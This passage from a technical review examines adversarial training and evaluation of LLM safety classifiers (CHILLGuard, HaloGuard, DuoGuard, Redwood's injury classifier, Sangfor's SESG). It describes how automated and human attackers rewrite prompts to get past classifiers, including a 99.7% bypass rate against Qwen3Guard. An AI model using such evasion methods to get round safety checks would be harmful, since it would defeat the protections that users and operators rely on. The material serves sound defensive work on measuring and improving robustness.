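| Rewrites of real prompts | 77,351 | 44% | 31,961 | 45% |
| Original user prompts | 2,513 | 14% | 1,184 | 21% |

Only 2.3% of the test texts are original user prompts. In training, the odds that a text is unsafe are about 1.3 to 1 if it comes from the social media pipeline and about 1 to 5 if it comes from PolyGuard. A classifier that recognised the source could therefore use it to help predict whether a text is unsafe. This would work about as well on the test set, where the proportion of unsafe texts from each of the two model-written sources is almost the same as in training.

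An ablation also fits this explanation. When the developers removed the prompt-based rewriting, the 4-billion-parameter classifier's F1 on the project's test set fell from 89.4 to 84.8, and the smallest classifier's fell from 82.7 to 75.8. But the rewrites are also meant to teach the classifier about concealed harm. Because the test set consists mostly of rewrites, the drops could come from knowing less about concealed harm, being less familiar with the rewrites' style, or both.

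Two facts are evidence against overfitting as the main explanation for *CHILLGuard*'s lead over Qwen3Guard. The lead is about 13 points on *CHILLGuard*'s own test set and 30 or more on ChineseSafe, Do-Not-Answer and SafetyPrompts. If it came mainly from a familiar style, it should shrink on other people's data. The competitors were also not built for *CHILLGuard*'s 31 categories, which would lower their scores on its test set regardless of style.

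The small deficit to PolyGuard is weak evidence either way. PolyGuard is a larger model, and its developers created one of the two test sets on which it leads. *CHILLGuard* also had an advantage on that set, because more than half of its training data comes from PolyGuard. *CHILLGuard* used the same pipeline to translate its training data and the test sets that were not in Chinese, so its classifier may also have benefited from a familiar translation style on those sets. F1 on the 1,184 original user prompts alone would be more informative than any of these comparisons.

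*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) studies differences between datasets more systematically. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 18 datasets that included harmful requests, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents. In ordinary cross-validation, where training and test texts come from the same datasets, the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B scored a random malicious prompt below a random harmless one 0.4% of the time (an AUC of 0.996). When Fomin tested on each dataset in turn after training only on the others, this error rate rose to 8.8% (an AUC of 0.912).

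The drop was between 8 and 16.5 points on all four language models Fomin tested this way. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Eleven of the datasets contained only one label, so a classifier that recognised one of them could label all of its prompts correctly.

Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts caused the drop. Deleting the 14 most suspicious features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, perhaps because other features carried the same information. The gap was also large (12.5 points) on five datasets that contained both labels. A held-out dataset often contains a kind of attack that the others lack, so unfamiliar attacks rather than unfamiliar style may explain some of the drop.

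Direct comparisons of human and machine text have a similar weakness. *NodeSyn* (2026) tested existing safety classifiers on queries about self-harm. One classifier labeled 13.7% of the human-written queries as safe, but 56.4% of those that the NodeSyn system generated. The generated queries are deliberately complex, so this difference does not show that the classifier was reacting to machine-written style.

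### What human adversaries revealed

Before language models were used as generators, researchers tested whether adversarial examples help a model with inputs from other sources. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages and randomly assigned them to groups. Workers in some groups earned a bonus for each question that a model answered wrongly, and the others wrote questions without interacting with a model. All groups saw the same passages, so the differences between their questions came from the adversarial task.

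The researchers trained models on equal numbers of three kinds of question: those that had fooled the model BERT, a random sample of everything the adversarial workers wrote, and ordinary questions. The table shows how often BERT then gave exactly the right answer on SQuAD, a separate collection of questions, averaged over ten runs. For the last column, they added the new questions to 23,100 existing ones.

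| New training questions | Trained on the new questions alone | Added to existing questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.5% |
| Questions that fooled BERT | 42.6% | 47.6% |
| Random sample from adversarial workers | 51.9% | 53.4% |
| Ordinary questions | 56.4% | 57.0% |

The adversarial questions helped, but less than the same number of ordinary questions. BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions on 9 of 12 outside collections, and by more than 10 points on six of them. On earlier adversarial test sets, training on adversarial questions usually worked better. For example, RoBERTa scored 9.1 points higher on questions that other workers had written to fool it when it was trained on the questions that had fooled BERT instead of ordinary ones. Dinan and colleagues had found the same advantage on adversarial test sets for offensive messages.

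The mix of questions may explain why. Among about 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 103 in the random sample of the adversarial workers' questions and only 50 among the questions that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers asked for them less often. Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT then removed many of the remaining date questions, so a model trained on the rest had less practice with an ordinary kind of question.

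Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers existing questions to edit, which would limit shifts in the mix of subjects. A loop that rewrites seeds already does something similar, although it can still shift the wording. The study is also limited to question answering, a single round and models that are now old. But it used randomisation and repeated runs, which makes its finding more reliable than most comparisons of published classifiers. If a loop's gains are measured only on adversarial test sets, its classifier may have become worse than one trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

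### Finding out whether the classifier uses the shortcut

Developers can start by checking whether the generator's style is recognisable. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell generated texts from human ones, using equal numbers of each, matched by subject and safety label. If the probe's accuracy on new texts is near 50%, it detected no difference in style. Accuracy of 95% means the style is recognisable, but the safety classifier may not use it.

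A recognisable style is also hard to erase afterwards. Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the source dataset. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by 0.02. The effect ranged from a gain of 21 points on one dataset to a loss of 34 on another. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to recognise attacks.

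To see how strongly a classifier depends on one source, developers can leave that source out and retrain. Fomin measures this for each feature j with

r(j) = the smallest value of w(j without dataset i) / w(j), over all datasets i

where w(j) is the feature's weight in the classifier. If a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the data and 0.06 when one dataset is missing, its r is 0.03, and its usefulness came almost entirely from that dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features had an r below 0.5. That threshold is a matter of choice, and the share ranges from 14% to 56% for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7. In an adversarial loop, developers could leave out one generator's texts instead. If their classifier has no separate, interpretable features, they can compare its scores on human texts before and after.

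Swapping generators at test time is a more direct check. A second generator, built on a different starting model, rewrites the same held-out seeds under the same instructions. The developers then measure recall on both generators' unsafe rewrites, with the classifier from before the round as a baseline. In this invented example, only the first generator's texts went into the training data:

| Classifier | Recall, first generator | Recall, second generator |
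|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 60% | 60% |
| After the round, if the gain transfers | 90% | 85% |
| After the round, if it does not | 90% | 63% |

The baseline is necessary because one generator may write texts that are easier to classify. The result in the bottom row could still mean either that the classifier learned the first generator's style or that the second generator hides harm in ways the first never used. Safe rewrites help to distinguish these explanations. If the false positive rate has risen on the first generator's safe texts but not on the second's, the classifier is probably reacting to style.

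The most specific test uses pairs that match in style but not in label. One generator writes both texts, with the same length and nearly the same words:

- "I would appreciate advice on removing the lock from my neighbour's bicycle before she notices."
- "I would appreciate advice on removing the lock from my own bicycle before my lesson starts."

When a harmful and a harmless text are written in the same style, a classifier that looks only at style gives both the same label. It labels half of the individual texts correctly but never both texts in a pair. Random guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs, so a score below 25% is a strong sign that the label depends on something the two texts share. That could be the word "lock" rather than the polite phrasing. To find out which, developers can rewrite each text in slang with the same meaning and count how often the label changes.

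Both prompts in a pair must go in the same set, either training or test. If the request about the neighbour's bicycle is in the training set and its twin is in the test set, a classifier may label the twin based on the subject it saw in training. *HaloGuard 1.0* therefore puts each prompt, its twin and all their variants and translations in the same set.

### Breaking the link between style and label

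The most direct remedy is to have the same generator write both the harmful and the harmless examples in the same way. *HaloGuard 1.0* shows the generator a real prompt and has it write a harmful text and a harmless counterpart in a single call. Both imitate the real prompt's length, tone and vocabulary but differ in intent. The source data contains 155,769 of these harmless counterparts. The developers also apply the same disguises and formatting to both labels, and have a model rewrite some texts to sound less machine-written.

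Kaushik and colleagues cite related evidence for matched pairs from their earlier work, in which crowdworkers edited existing documents so that a different label applied. Models trained on the edited documents generalised better to other data.

The twins could create a new shortcut. *HaloGuard 1.0* writes them from nine fixed angles, including law, history and journalism, so the classifier might learn to treat a scholarly tone as a sign that a prompt is safe. To counter this, the paper gives some harmful prompts an educational or research pretext. The smaller of its two classifiers has an average F1 of 90.9 and a false positive rate of 4.3% on seven benchmarks, but these scores do not isolate the benefit of any one measure. The generator also imitated real prompts from the training portions of four of the benchmarks, so the classifier had already been trained on prompts in their style.

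If a batch is already unbalanced, developers can generate more texts with the rarer label or discard some with the more common one. In the worked example, they could generate 1,600 more safe texts or discard 1,600 unsafe ones. They could also give each of the 200 safe texts nine times the weight, but then a few unusual examples would have a large influence. Fomin tried several corrections, including reweighting, balancing the labels and training the model so that a second network could not identify which dataset a text came from. Seven methods changed accuracy on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, and none came close to closing the gap. It is therefore better to generate balanced data from the start than to rely on a correction during training.

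Developers should check length separately by comparing the safe and unsafe texts directly. The 200-character limit that Deng and colleagues set still allows a 60-character request to grow to 260. If safe rewrites average 60 characters and unsafe ones 200, they can all meet the limit while a classifier could almost tell the label from length alone. *HaloGuard 1.0* assigns each text a length range, and its developers found that models tend to write about one range longer than asked. They compensate by requesting shorter texts and not letting very short ones be expanded.

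*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) studies producing harmful training text by altering a model's internal activations as it writes. The paper finds that the text drifts in length and loses variety, and warns that a classifier trained on it may overfit to these flaws and fail on real content. It recommends testing the classifier on an independent collection of real harmful text before deployment, because held-out generated text would have the same flaws.

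Adding human-written data in every round is useful, but more data alone does not remove the shortcut. If the school added another 100,000 balanced human texts, the generated share would fall from 17% to under 2%, yet a text in the generator's style would still be unsafe nine times out of ten. Safe human texts that resemble the generator's style would weaken the link between that style and the unsafe label, as would unsafe texts in ordinary language. The rest of the human data mainly protects performance on familiar inputs. In the study by Kaushik and colleagues, BERT answered 34.5% of the original validation questions exactly after training only on questions that had fooled it, and 72.2% when training also included the original data. On SQuAD, however, that mixture still did worse than one with ordinary questions.

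Using several generators makes it harder for the classifier to rely on phrases that one model overuses. This works only if each generator writes both safe and unsafe texts. If one wrote all the unsafe texts and another all the safe ones, the classifier could learn to tell the generators apart instead. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses different models for different groups of languages, but within each language the same model translates both safe and unsafe texts. Training on more sources still doesn't guarantee that a classifier will work well on a new one. Fomin's classifiers were each trained on 16 datasets and still did much worse on the one left out.

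Developers can also filter out generated texts that don't resemble real ones, as Ilin and colleagues did. Their large gain on ToxicChat shows that generated text can be adapted to a known target, but it provides little evidence of how well the classifier would handle text from users who write differently.

The gain may also have come partly from better labels. The filter compares the embedding of each generated text with those of real examples that have the same label, and the researchers suggest taking these embeddings from an existing safety classifier. A harmless text mislabeled "unsafe" would then look unlike the real unsafe texts, so the filter would remove it whatever its style.

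The researchers describe comparing each generated text with the average embedding of the real examples, but their formula uses the closest real example, so anyone reproducing the filter also has to choose between the two versions. Suppose the real unsafe texts fall into three equally large groups whose embeddings are at right angles to one another. A generated text identical to one of the real texts has a similarity of 1 to its closest match but only 1/√3, or 0.58, to the average. With the threshold of 0.60, the filter would keep this text under the formula and discard it under the description. The closest-example version preserves more variety, but one odd real example can let through many generated texts that resemble it.

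Both versions partly work against the loop's purpose, because an attack that no real user has tried yet will look unlike real text. A reasonable compromise is to apply the filter to the ordinary generated examples and have people review the hard examples it would reject. The real texts should come from the service's own users, and the developers should test the classifier on messages they didn't use for the filtering.

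## Testing whether the classifier became more robust

After several rounds, a classifier will usually catch more of the texts that the loop produces, but it may still miss other texts that attackers write. Developers should therefore test robustness on examples from outside the loop, and freeze the classifier's weights and threshold before testing. They should also run the same tests on the version from before the first round, because a recall of 90% is no evidence of progress if the old version also reached 90%.

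The table lists five tests in increasing order of the resources they require. If a version of the classifier fails the first two, it is not worth running the last.

| Test data | What the test can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages written by people | How often the classifier errs in everyday use | How it copes with people who try to fool it |
| Harmless look-alikes | Whether it flags sensitive subjects and odd formats instead of harm | How many users this affects, since such messages are rarer in real traffic |
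| Attacks from earlier rounds | Whether it has kept what it learned | Whether it can handle new attacks |
| Held-out attack families, meaning types of attack kept out of training | Whether the training helps against unfamiliar attacks | Whether it resists an attacker who learns from its verdicts |
| A fresh attacker that adapts to the final classifier | How much effort each new error costs that attacker | Whether a better attacker would succeed |

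### Ordinary messages and harmless look-alikes

Suppose 1 in 1,000 messages is harmful, and a classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless messages, or 999. Its precision is

95 / (95 + 999) = 8.7%

More than 90% of flags are wrong. Even perfect recall would raise precision to only 9.1%. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the flags to be right.

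A balanced test set can therefore make a bad tradeoff look good. Suppose retraining raises recall from 80% to 95% and the false positive rate from 1% to 2%. If half the test prompts are harmful, F1 rises from 0.88 to 0.96. In the traffic described above, the new version catches 15 more harmful messages per 100,000 but blocks 999 more harmless ones, or about 67 for each additional harmful message caught. A company might accept that when the classifier detects requests for help with weapons, but not when it detects insults.

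Measuring a small false positive rate requires a large sample. At a true rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 harmless messages contains one false positive on average, and finding none or three would not be unusual. A sample of 50,000 contains about 50, give or take 7. Checking a sample this large is practical when harm is rare, because people need to read only the flagged messages. Recall is harder to measure on real traffic. If 0.1% of messages are harmful, a sample of 50,000 contains only about 50 harmful ones, and reviewers would have to search all the unflagged messages for those the classifier missed. Developers therefore usually measure recall on a separate collection of harmful prompts.

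Harmless messages that resemble harmful ones need their own test because a low overall false positive rate can hide errors that fall on a few users. Suppose 2% of harmless messages concern sensitive subjects. If the classifier flags 20% of those and 0.2% of the rest, its overall false positive rate is only about 0.6%, but two thirds of the false positives come from that 2%, whose senders might be nurses or security researchers.

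One collection of look-alikes is not enough to test for over-blocking. Qi and colleagues' final classifier passed 97.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest but only 80.0% of those in JBB-Benign. JBB-Benign has just 100 prompts, so its result has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

### The Redwood Research project

A project at Redwood Research shows how differently the same classifier can perform on ordinary text and under attack. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried to build a classifier that would almost never miss a physical injury in a story. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and the classifier had to reject the new sentence if it introduced an injury to a character. The researchers used injuries as a stand-in for catastrophic errors because people can recognise them without special training.

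The first classifier had 304 million parameters. It trained on 166,210 labelled snippets of fan fiction with machine-written continuations, about 10% of them injurious. The team then collected new training examples from three sources, one after another:

1. **Contractors working by hand.** They wrote snippets that they considered injurious but to which the classifier gave a score below 0.05. This produced 1,492 training examples.
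2. **Automatic paraphrases.** The language model GPT-3 reworded the contractors' snippets, and the team kept only the versions that the classifier accepted. This produced 12,514 examples.
3. **Contractors with a rewriting tool.** The tool highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements, ranked by how much they lowered it. This produced 4,904 examples.

People labelled all of these examples again. They found an injury in 46% of the handwritten snippets and in only 21% of the paraphrases. If the paraphrases had kept the contractors' label, almost four in five would have been mislabelled. Selecting texts that the classifier accepts also selects for harmless texts, as it does in loops with a trained generator.

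The team timed contractors as they attacked the first classifier and the final one, which had trained on all three sources. The team kept the number of training examples the same by removing one ordinary snippet for each adversarial one it added. The table shows the average minutes per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
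| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |

Training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find an error with the tool. In an eight-hour day, a contractor using it could still find about 18 errors in the final classifier, compared with 37 in the first.

In the main experiment with the tool, Ziegler and colleagues took several precautions that other teams could copy. Each day, they randomly assigned each contractor a classifier without revealing which one. They allotted equal time to attacking each classifier instead of collecting an equal number of attacks, and had other people confirm that each successful snippet contained an injury.

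The team saved the attacks on each version of the classifier and tried them on the other versions. The final version resisted most attacks that had beaten earlier versions. Attacks that beat the final version worked almost as well on the earlier ones, so most of its remaining errors were old errors that training had not fixed.

Training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. The team collected 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious. The first and final classifiers each missed two of these, and an intermediate version missed three. Random sampling would therefore find about one miss per 50,000 snippets, yet a contractor with the tool could find one in the first classifier within 15 minutes.

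The test was also too small to detect an improvement. If training had halved a miss rate of 0.1%, the expected number of misses would have fallen from 2.4 to 1.2, a difference that random variation could easily obscure. With ten times as many snippets, the expected numbers would have been 24 and 12, a barely detectable difference, and people would have had to label a million snippets.

The low miss rate also depended on a very strict threshold. The classifiers rejected any continuation that scored above about 0.002, which blocked roughly a quarter of the harmless ones. This did little harm in story writing, because the language model could generate another continuation, and human raters found the filtered stories almost as good as unfiltered ones. Such a strict threshold would be a bigger problem for screening users' questions to a chatbot, because the system can't generate a replacement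 for a blocked question.

The team first presented the project as progress towards highly reliable systems. It later said that its announcement had been too positive and that the results fell well short of its aim, which was a classifier with no failures that anyone could find. A researcher using the rewriting tool had written an unmistakably violent example in about 40 minutes, and the final classifier gave it a 0.1% probability of being injurious.

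A follow-up analysis suggested that the classifier had barely learned from the attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, it labelled more than 99% of the held-back snippets from the rewriting tool as harmless, although people had found injuries in about two thirds of them. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier detecting features typical of the contractors' snippets and rating those snippets as slightly more likely to contain an injury. That would slow down the same contractors but wouldn't protect against anyone who wrote differently.

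The team gave several reasons for the weak result. The model was small. The instructions rewarded contractors for the lowest possible score, so they wrote borderline injuries instead of obvious ones. During the final attack, the team had retrained the classifier only once, and many contractors kept repeating a simple trick that worked. Because better choices might have led to a better result, the team did not conclude that adversarial training fails. The timing results are still useful, but they measure how long it takes to find any error, and for a safety classifier, how long it takes to find a serious one matters more.

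### Old attacks and unfamiliar ones

Qi and colleagues ran the same kind of test with automatic attackers, using the seven versions they had saved as the pool of strategies grew from 50 to 200. The attacker had up to 60 attempts at each harmful request. An attempt counted as a success only if the classifier let the text through and GPT-4o judged that it had kept its harmful intent.

Later classifiers held up better against earlier attackers, but the attacker with 150 strategies got past the first saved classifier on 84% of requests.

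This figure is not comparable to a miss rate on single messages. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, 60 attempts would succeed on

1 − 0.97⁶⁰ = 84%

of requests. A classifier with a recall of 97% on individual attempts could produce the same result. Any attack success rate therefore needs to come with the number of attempts allowed.

All seven attackers also came from the same initial pool, so success against them could reflect familiarity with one method. To test for this, Qi and colleagues kept whole families of attacks out of training. They grouped attacks into families by how they work rather than how they are worded, used harmful requests that were also absent from training, and removed near-duplicates through automatic comparison and manual review. A random split would have been a much weaker test because it would have put attacks from the same family in both the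 training and test data.

They applied 30 strategies from these families to 100 requests and tested every classifier on the same resulting texts. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Classifier | Held-out attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Full system, at 50 strategies | 54% |
| Full system, at 200 strategies | 26% |
| Growing pool without feedback from the classifier, final version | 38% |
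| Fixed pool of 50 strategies, final version | 49% |

This is good evidence that training on one set of attacks can help against others. Training with the fixed pool helped much less, which suggests that variety in the training attacks matters for transfer. But the fixed pool was only a quarter of the growing pool's final size. A fixed pool of 200 strategies would have shown how much of the difference came from adding strategies gradually.

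Even the best version of the classifier missed about one held-out attack in four, although its average recall on nine public collections of harmful prompts was 95.0%. An attacker who could see its verdicts and adjust would probably evade it more often than these fixed attacks did. The test also contained no harmless prompts disguised in the same unfamiliar ways, so the classifier could have improved partly by flagging anything unusual.

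The number of texts in such a test exaggerates how much evidence it provides. A classifier that doesn't recognise one strategy may miss all 100 requests rewritten with it, and those 100 errors have a single cause. Developers should report results for each family separately, and calculate the margin of error from the number of families or strategies, not texts.

### Six rounds, seven versions

Ming and colleagues also tested transfer by training their classifier against six threats in turn and testing every version on all six, including those it had not yet trained on. The training examples were machine-written, but the test prompts came mostly from real traffic.

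The next table shows F1 for the original version (v0), the versions just before and just after each threat's round, and the final version (v6). The first column of scores shows the F1 a classifier would get by flagging every prompt, calculated from the number of harmful and harmless prompts in each test set.

| Threat, in order of training | Flag everything | v0 | Just before its round | Just after its round | v6 |
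|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 69.8 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 69.4 | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 82.1 | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Gambling | 64.2 | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 79.7 | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical symbols | 62.4 | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

On every threat, the classifier improved far more from that threat's own training round than from all the rounds before it. On requests disguised with mathematical symbols, F1 rose from 58.0 to 68.7 over five rounds of training on other threats, then to 97.0 after one round of training on these requests. An F1 of 68.7 is only about six points higher than a classifier would score by flagging every prompt. The loop quickly fixed the errors the company had identified, but gave limited protection against threats the classifier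 had not yet been trained on.

A classifier can improve on known threats without improving on unknown ones. In the fifth round, the corrective GRPO stage improved the classifier on every known threat but lowered its F1 on mathematical symbols, an untrained threat, from 73.2 to 68.7. In the first round, the same kind of stage raised F1 on dangerous safety advice, which was also untrained at that point, from 69.4 to 71.3. Each result comes from a single run, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Developers who test only on the threats they have trained on would miss both changes.

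The way the company collected its test prompts may exaggerate the gains. Ming and colleagues describe the sets as harmful traffic that the deployed classifier let through and harmless traffic that it wrongly flagged, with some harmless prompts added by staff. A classifier scores zero on a test set made up only of its own errors, while another that is no better overall but makes different errors will score much higher. The description can't fit every example, since v0 caught 97.4% of the harmful role-play prompts, but the selection probably still lowered v0's scores. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which was not trained in this loop, scored 93.4 on classical Chinese, compared with 72.7 for v0.

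To check their results on attacks from outside the company, Ming and colleagues also tested the final version on three published attacks that use classical Chinese, role-play and symbolic logic. It reached F1 scores of 94.0, 97.1 and 92.4. These sets contain only harmful prompts, so recall R follows directly from F1:

R = F1 / (2 − F1)

The scores correspond to recall of 89%, 94% and 86%. On the third set, an F1 of 92.4 means the classifier missed 71 of 500 prompts. These results are evidence that the training carries over to other people's versions of the same disguises, but they don't measure false positives.

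### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a classifier catches all of n harmful test prompts. If it misses a share p of such prompts in general, the probability of seeing no misses is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This probability falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. If none of the n prompts is missed, developers can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/n. That limit is 0.3% for 1,000 prompts, and showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes 30,000. Each miss raises the limit, to about 6.3/n with two misses, so the final Redwood classifier's miss rate on ordinary injurious snippets could have been as high as 0.26%.

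The calculation assumes that the test prompts are independent and come from the same distribution as the prompts the classifier will face. Three thousand rewrites of 100 seed prompts are not 3,000 independent tests. The limit is also invalid if the developers retrain the classifier on its test-set errors and then rerun the same test.

Adaptive attackers break the assumption that future prompts will come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Suppose a classifier misses one in 100,000 of the prompts in some large collection. A random test of 3,000 prompts has a 97% chance of finding no misses, which would put the upper limit on the miss rate at 0.1%. But an attacker who finds one of the missed prompts can send it repeatedly, and the classifier will then miss 100% of that attacker's messages. Even an attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts has a 63% chance of at least one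 success in 1,000 independent attempts if the miss rate is 0.1%.

The attacks by Qi and colleagues on Qwen3Guard, the classifier they started from, show how large the gap can be between detecting fixed prompts and withstanding an attacker who adapts. Qwen3Guard flagged 98.2% of HarmBench's harmful prompts in their original wording. When the attacker could rewrite the prompts and respond to the classifier's verdicts, it got past the classifier on 99.7% of requests within 60 attempts, and needed 2.7 attempts on average. The figure was still 99.2% when a second model judged whether the texts had kept their harmful intent, so wrongly counted successes don't explain the result.

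Training against one attacker may give little protection from another. The same attacker succeeded on 97% to 100% of requests against three chat models from *MAGIC*, which had been trained against a different attacker. This result may not apply to classifiers, but it is a reason to run the final test with an attacker that was not used in the training loop.

The attacker used to test a safety classifier should start from a different model and new seeds than the training loop did, and it should see only what a real user could see. It learns from each verdict, whereas the check for overfitting to style uses another generator's texts, which do not adapt to the classifier. The developers should give the attacker the same number of attempts against the original classifier and the final one, have people confirm a sample of its successes, and count how many attempts each success took. They should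 also have it try to get harmless requests flagged. Once they train the classifier on its successes, the attacker becomes part of the loop, so the next evaluation needs a new one.

The rule of three can still be useful here if it is applied to hours of effort instead of prompts. If 20 skilled people each spend eight hours attacking the classifier and find no serious error, their rate of success is probably below 3/160 per hour, or one error in about 53 hours. This limit assumes that their chance of success stays constant, and it applies only to people with similar skills, tools and access. Once an attacker shares a successful prompt online, others can use it without spending time finding their own.

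### Leads over other classifiers

Many papers compare their classifier with well-known competitors on public benchmarks. Deng and colleagues' *DuoGuard*, which has half a billion parameters, has an average F1 of 74.9 in English, compared with 63.4 for Meta's 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard3. This comparison is useful to a company choosing between finished products, but it does not show how much the adversarial loop contributed, because the two classifiers also differ in their base models, training data and definitions of harm.

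The lead varies widely between benchmarks:

| English benchmark | *DuoGuard* | LlamaGuard3, 8 billion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.4 | −6.1 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 | −8.2 |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 | +16.1 |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 70.1 | +16.0 |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 48.5 | +43.2 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 40.5 | +8.0 |

RTP-LX, a benchmark that tests whether models detect toxic language, accounts for more than 60% of the total lead. Without it, the average lead falls from 11.5 points to 5.2. A classifier built mainly to detect dangerous requests may pass crude language because its policy allows it, and that counts as an error on a benchmark with a different policy.

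Training data could explain part of *DuoGuard*'s lead on BeaverTails, since its seed data included BeaverTails examples. Deng and colleagues removed any overlap with the test data, but their classifier could still learn BeaverTails' subjects, style and labelling habits. F1 also depends on the threshold each developer chose, and in the runs by Ilin and colleagues, F1 fell while AUPR rose.

Deng and colleagues removed one of these differences by comparing two classifiers with the same base model, the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2. The one they trained on their final dataset reached an average F1 of 75.7 in English, compared with 45.2 for LlamaGuard3. The gap must therefore come mostly from the training, but the final dataset contains 2.06 million seed examples as well as the loop's output. A classifier trained on the seeds alone might also have beaten LlamaGuard3 by a wide margin.

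The project's own first-round gain, from 63.3 to 70.8, is more informative because the base model and seeds stayed the same. Even this gain could come partly from having more text, or more text in languages other than English. Separating the causes would take four classifiers with the same base model:

- One trained on the seeds alone.
- One trained on the seeds and additional ordinary examples.
- One trained on the seeds and the same number of rewrites from an untrained generator.
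- One trained on the seeds and the same number of rewrites from the full loop.

The added examples should have the same mix of languages and labels in each case. Comparing the first two classifiers shows the effect of more data, comparing the second and third shows the effect of rewriting, and comparing the third and fourth shows the effect of training the generator on the classifier's errors. The developers should train each version several times, set each version's threshold to give the same false positive rate on ordinary messages, and then compare recall on held-out attack families and against the fresh attacker.

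## Running the loop on a deployed classifier

Before release, developers decide which weaknesses the generator should look for. After release, attackers and customers find others, and the loop can start from those. Developers then have a few real failures to work from instead of a large set of seeds, and they have to fix the classifier without breaking it for current users.

### How Sangfor repairs a missed threat

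Ming and colleagues describe a complete example called SESG, short for Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails. Sangfor has used it as the main way to update its commercial classifier since April 2026. Despite the name, staff start every round:

1. **Confirmation.** Staff learn of new disguises from customers, internal attack exercises, research papers and security forums. New harmful subjects come to light mainly through customers, such as a bank that reports gambling requests getting through.
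2. **Evidence.** Staff collect at least 30 examples and describe the threat, including what should still count as harmless.
3. **Generation.** Language models write about 4,000 records, half of them harmful. For a new disguise, they derive rewriting rules from the examples and apply them to plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000 labelled prompts. For a new subject, they imitate the examples and vary the details.
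4. **Validation.** A model checks each record's format and label. For a disguise, the system also checks that the batch covers all ten of the company's harm categories. It sends failures back to the generator, then rebalances the batch around the deployed classifier's errors.
5. **Retraining.** The system trains a new classifier from the base model on the records kept from every round.
6. **Routing.** The new version's F1 scores determine what happens next.

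The routing rule has three outcomes:

- **F1 below 90 on the new threat:** generate new data. If this fails a second time, staff take over.
- **F1 of 95 or above, and no earlier threat has lost more than 5 points:** deploy.
- **Anything else:** run a corrective stage of GRPO and test again.

A version that scored 96 on gambling but fell from 98 to 91 on role-play would therefore go to the corrective stage. Two of the six rounds with published results needed that stage.

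The thresholds are stricter than the test data can support. The test set for dangerous safety advice has only 128 harmful and 56 harmless prompts. A classifier that misses six harmful prompts and wrongly flags six harmless ones has an F1 of 95.3, and one more miss lowers it to 94.9, so a single prompt can determine whether a version is deployed. Ming and colleagues also do not mention a separate test set for routing. If routing used the published test sets, every deployed version would score at least 95 on its new threat, because versions that scored lower would not have been deployed.

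### Finding threats that nobody has reported

SESG also searches live traffic for subjects that are missing from the training data. It turns each message x into an embedding, finds the ten most similar training examples and computes a novelty score:

s(x) = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over those ten examples

A question about bicycle locks might have an average similarity of 0.90 to its nearest neighbours, which gives a score of 0.10. A betting tip with an average similarity of 0.55 would score 0.45. The system scores every training example against the others and sets the threshold at the value that 99% of those scores fall below. It recalculates this threshold after each round, so a subject stops looking new once the classifier has trained on it.

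Even if live traffic matched the training data, about 1% of messages would exceed the threshold, or 10,000 in a million. The system therefore groups similar messages above the threshold and alerts staff only when a group has at least 30 members. Staff then decide whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise.

The score does not use the training labels or the classifier's verdict. A request to break a bicycle lock could score low because the training data contains many harmless questions about locks. The minimum group size also hides rare threats, including those where a single missed message could do serious damage. Ming and colleagues do not say how many threats the score has found, so customers' reports may account for most of the threats found.

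### Time saved and threats closed

| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm the threat and prepare the evidence | 2 |
| Models generate the records | 5 |
| The system validates and rebalances them | 3 |
| The new classifier trains | 6 |
| **Total** | **16** |
| Total with the corrective stage | 24 |

Sangfor's staff used to take 40 to 90 hours per threat, labelling data by hand and retraining several times. Ming and colleagues say that SESG needs about a fifth of that time, which is consistent with a 16-hour round replacing 80 hours of manual work. The system is only about twice as fast as the quicker manual repairs. It probably saves a larger share of staff time, because people work on a typical round for only about two hours.

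Repair time is measured from when staff begin confirming the threat, so it excludes any time attackers have already spent using it. Suppose a new disguise circulates for two weeks before anybody notices. Cutting the repair from 90 hours to 16 then shortens the total exposure from 17.8 days to 14.7, about 17%. For threats that spread unnoticed, faster detection would help more than faster retraining.

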